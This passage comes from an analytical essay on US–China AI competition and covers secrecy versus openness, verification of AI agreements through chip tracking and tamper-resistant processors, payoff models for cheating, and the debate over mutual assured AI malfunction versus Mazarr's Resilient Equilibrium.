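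A country whose performance is ahead by *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)), where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives it a 52% chance if *m* is 1, 65% if *m* is 6, and 95% if *m* is 30. In a plotted example with strong enmity between the two countries, openness about capabilities is safer than secrecy when *m* is below 6 and more dangerous when *m* is above 6.

Soviet secrecy misled the Americans in the 1950s. Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately expected hundreds of them as early as 1959. The United States hurried to catch up. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

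Sputnik had the opposite effect. The Soviet Union openly showed a small lead when it launched the satellite in October 1957, and the American programme, which had been slow and low in priority, sped up at once. Emery-Xu and colleagues picked each case to illustrate one of the model's predictions, so the history doesn't test the model.

Governments negotiating an AI agreement should therefore be careful about what they let inspectors report. If two governments each think the other is far ahead, both would benefit from learning that it isn't. But if they are nearly level and think a lead of a few weeks would be decisive, they might be safer if inspectors reported only whether each was complying.

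### Chips, data centres and training runs

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* sorts ways of checking by how much cooperation they need. Some, such as satellite photographs and spying, need little or none. Others, such as inspections, need the suspected country's permission, and a third group depends on rules about the chips themselves.

A large data centre is hard to hide because it is big and uses a great deal of electricity. The most advanced chips are also fairly easy to track at the start, since very few factories can make them. They are much harder to track after dealers resell them or smugglers take them across a border.

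Training is the hardest thing to check from outside, because the same chips can train a new model or run an existing one for customers. Outsiders also can't see a researcher think of a better algorithm. Hinton said that monitoring would require access to all of a rival's servers, which is roughly right for the methods that exist now.

Researchers are working on better ways to verify AI agreements. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examines how states could do this. According to its publisher, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the report covers five families of agreement, and an ideal scheme would prove compliance while protecting both sides' most important secrets. No such scheme is ready. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, 2025) sets out six layers of checks on large-scale AI and concludes that the research problems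 involved "need significant progress" before states could be confident in the results. Sacks's complaint that "we can't verify" was a fair description of the present, but it is also a reason to fund the research.

### Chips that report on themselves

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, propose sealing an extra processor in a tamper-resistant casing with each AI chip. The processor could prove to a foreign government what the chip had been doing, or stop the chip from breaking agreed rules. In principle, it could confirm that a chip had not been used in a banned training run without revealing what it had been used for.

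Each country would worry that the other had hidden a flaw in the processor's design. The fear is plausible, since people have long suspected the US National Security Agency of weakening two American encryption standards. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the two countries could design the processor together. If they trusted each other too little for that, each could supply its own processor, and the chip would shut down if the two processors gave different results.

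Inspectors would also have to watch the factories. Under the plan, they would thoroughly test about one in every 1,000 finished devices. If a cheat slipped 1,000 altered chips through, the inspectors would have a 63% chance of picking at least one (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). With about 400 altered chips, they would have a 33% chance, which is enough to deter the ruler who sees no danger. They would almost certainly detect a banned training run on 10,000 altered chips.

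Sampling is much less likely to catch small violations. Smuggling a finished model out of the system might take only one altered chip, and the testers would have a 0.1% chance of finding it. Sampling would also miss chips from a secret factory and the many older chips made without the extra processor. Aarne and Petrie propose that governments register the older chips, and they rely on intelligence agencies to look for secret sites.

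### When breaking the agreement pays

Aarne and Petrie also estimate how good detection has to be. They assign a value of 1 to an agreement that both sides keep, 1.5 to winning the race that would follow a breach, and 0 to defeat or catastrophe. They give the race a 10% risk of catastrophe. If *w* is the chance that the first side to cheat wins, cheating is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × *w*, which exceeds 1 only if *w* is above 74%.

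Quick detection would keep *w* near 50%, because the other side could respond before the cheat had gained much. An agreement could then survive even if some violations went undetected, as long as the important ones were caught early. But the 74% figure depends heavily on what the cheat values. The first two rows below use the paper's assumptions, and the others extend its formula.

| What the ruler values | Cheating pays if his chance of winning is above |
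|---|---|
| Their example | 74% |
| Winning is worth 2 | 56% |
| Catastrophe is worth −2 | 89% |
| Defeat is worth 0.5 | 61% |

A ruler's concern for his citizens can make him either less or more tempted to start a race. He is less tempted if that concern makes him dread catastrophe more than defeat. But if he cares mainly that his people live, and expects them to live tolerably after a defeat, he has less to fear from losing a race and is more tempted to start one. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that equating defeat with catastrophe is unrealistic for this reason.

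If the risk of catastrophe is above one third, their formula implies that cheating is never worthwhile, even for someone certain to win. They don't believe this either. A cheat with a big enough lead could reduce the risk by using some of that lead to work on safety. The "None" in the earlier table is suspect for the same reason.

The leader may also be reluctant to join an agreement. If winning is still worth 1.5 and the United States sees an 80% chance of winning an open race, an equal agreement is its better choice only when the risk of catastrophe is above 17%. China could try to make up the difference with concessions.

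Chips that prevent violations and chips that only report them have different weaknesses. If the chips only report violations, both countries keep a huge stock of unrestricted computing power, and a collapse of the agreement could start a very fast race. If the chips prevent violations, a country that gets around the controls gains a larger advantage, because its rival's chips are still restricted.

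### Threatening to stop a dash

Detection deters cheating only if it has consequences. The American and British governments found out about the Soviet germ weapons programme and protested repeatedly, but the programme continued. In the first example of this section, the cheating side got 1 if it was caught, because the other side went back to racing. If the other side did nothing, the cheating side would still get 3, and no chance of detection would deter it. If a harsher penalty cut that payoff to −1, a 20% chance of detection would be enough.

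Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed such a penalty in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect that a state rushing to build superintelligence would provoke its rivals to sabotage the project, and that fear of sabotage would deter states from trying. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Mazarr quotes their argument at length in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

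They assume that states value their own survival. They write that "survival is threatened" if a rival loses control of a superintelligence. It is equally threatened if the rival keeps control and is strong enough to dominate everyone else. A ruler therefore has a reason to stop a rival's project whether or not he trusts its engineers.

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) makes clearer whose survival is at stake. He breaks the argument into three claims, taking the United States as the leader, and says how confident he is in each if the earlier ones are true.

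| Claim | Delaney's confidence |
|---|---|
| China expects near-total loss of power if the US alone builds superintelligence | 70% |
| China then acts and delays American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| The US backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

The probabilities multiply to about a 25% chance that the threat would slow AI development. Delaney defines loss of power as the Communist Party falling or China ceasing to be a great power, neither of which requires anyone in China to die. The threat therefore doesn't depend on the presumption that the government cares about its people, and neither did the Cold War threats against the Party and the army.

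Concern for citizens matters once the confrontation begins, because sabotage could lead to nuclear war. That risk gives the racing government a reason to back down, and Delaney expects American voters to care much more about avoiding such a war than about dominating the world. But it also gives the other government a reason not to carry out the sabotage. The side that seems to mind war less has the advantage, so each government would have a reason to look indifferent to its people's deaths, as Mao did in Moscow. An offer of mutual restraint, however, works better the more each government seems to care.

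### Objections to sabotage, and some replies

Mazarr and two colleagues at RAND doubt the threat is believable. They argue that neither country could disable hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Delaney replies that the computing power for the most advanced AI is still concentrated in relatively few places, and that protecting it would take money and time, so the attacker might catch up in the meantime. The reply is reasonable for now, but it gets weaker as countries build more data centres.

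Another objection is that nobody knows how far a government can go before its rival acts. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves in many small steps, and a racing government could take each one without ever giving its rival a clear moment to act. Delaney answers that vague threats can deter too. Russia doesn't know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but it is still more cautious than it would be if NATO countries never fired. A government could also start with mild measures to show its rival what it won't tolerate.

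That answer helps deter cheating but doesn't prevent mistaken attacks. Mazarr expects each side to watch the other with something close to paranoia, and doubts that intelligence on a rival's progress would ever be good enough to justify starting a war. Suppose getting caught is worth −1, as above, and a government that keeps its promise still has a 10% chance of being attacked by mistake. Keeping the promise is then worth 2.6 instead of 3, and the chance of detection needed to deter cheating rises from 20% to 28%. A threat of sabotage therefore needs verification good enough both to catch cheating and to avoid attacks on governments that keep their promises.

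The threat may also fail to deter the country that is racing fastest. Mazarr points out that a country which reached superintelligence before its rival acted might be able to prevent the attack. A government that expects this has a reason to hurry and to hide its work. Delaney himself thinks that, without verification, each side would feel pressure to break out first. Verification would also make the threat less necessary, because it would help the governments reach and keep an agreement.

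### Promising not to attack

Mazarr's alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, begins with both countries formally promising not to attack each other's AI projects. He calls this restraint, but the United States would keep investing in AI so that it never falls decisively behind. The United States would also gather better intelligence on AI progress and accidents and, above all, make its power grids, computer networks and AI industry harder to cripple.

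He thinks this would be enough because he expects superintelligence to arrive gradually, and in some fields long before others. No single step would then let one country disarm the other, and neither would have a good reason to start a war. He compares his plan to the Cold War balance, in which each side was safe because it could still retaliate after an attack. He says MAIM reverses this logic by relying on the threat to strike first.

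His plan is the less dangerous of the two if he is right about the pace, but it offers little if he is wrong, because it leaves both countries free to race. Preparing society for cyberattacks and engineered diseases would help against the smaller disasters he expects, but probably not against a superintelligence that nobody could control. He also concedes that promises alone would not settle much, because the two governments trust each other so little.

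In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller notes that a country can't fully protect its AI industry and also leave it exposed to reassure a rival. He favours measures that reassure the rival without making the country vulnerable. For instance, the leading country could avoid boasting about the military power that AGI will bring, since a rival that expects to lose everything may take desperate risks, as Japan did in 1941.

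Some ways of protecting the AI industry would also make an agreement harder to check. Mazarr's plan includes hiding and dispersing parts of it so that no single attack could destroy it. Inspectors wouldn't be able to find the hidden data centres either, so the other government would have to guess whether its rival was guarding against sabotage or getting ready to race.
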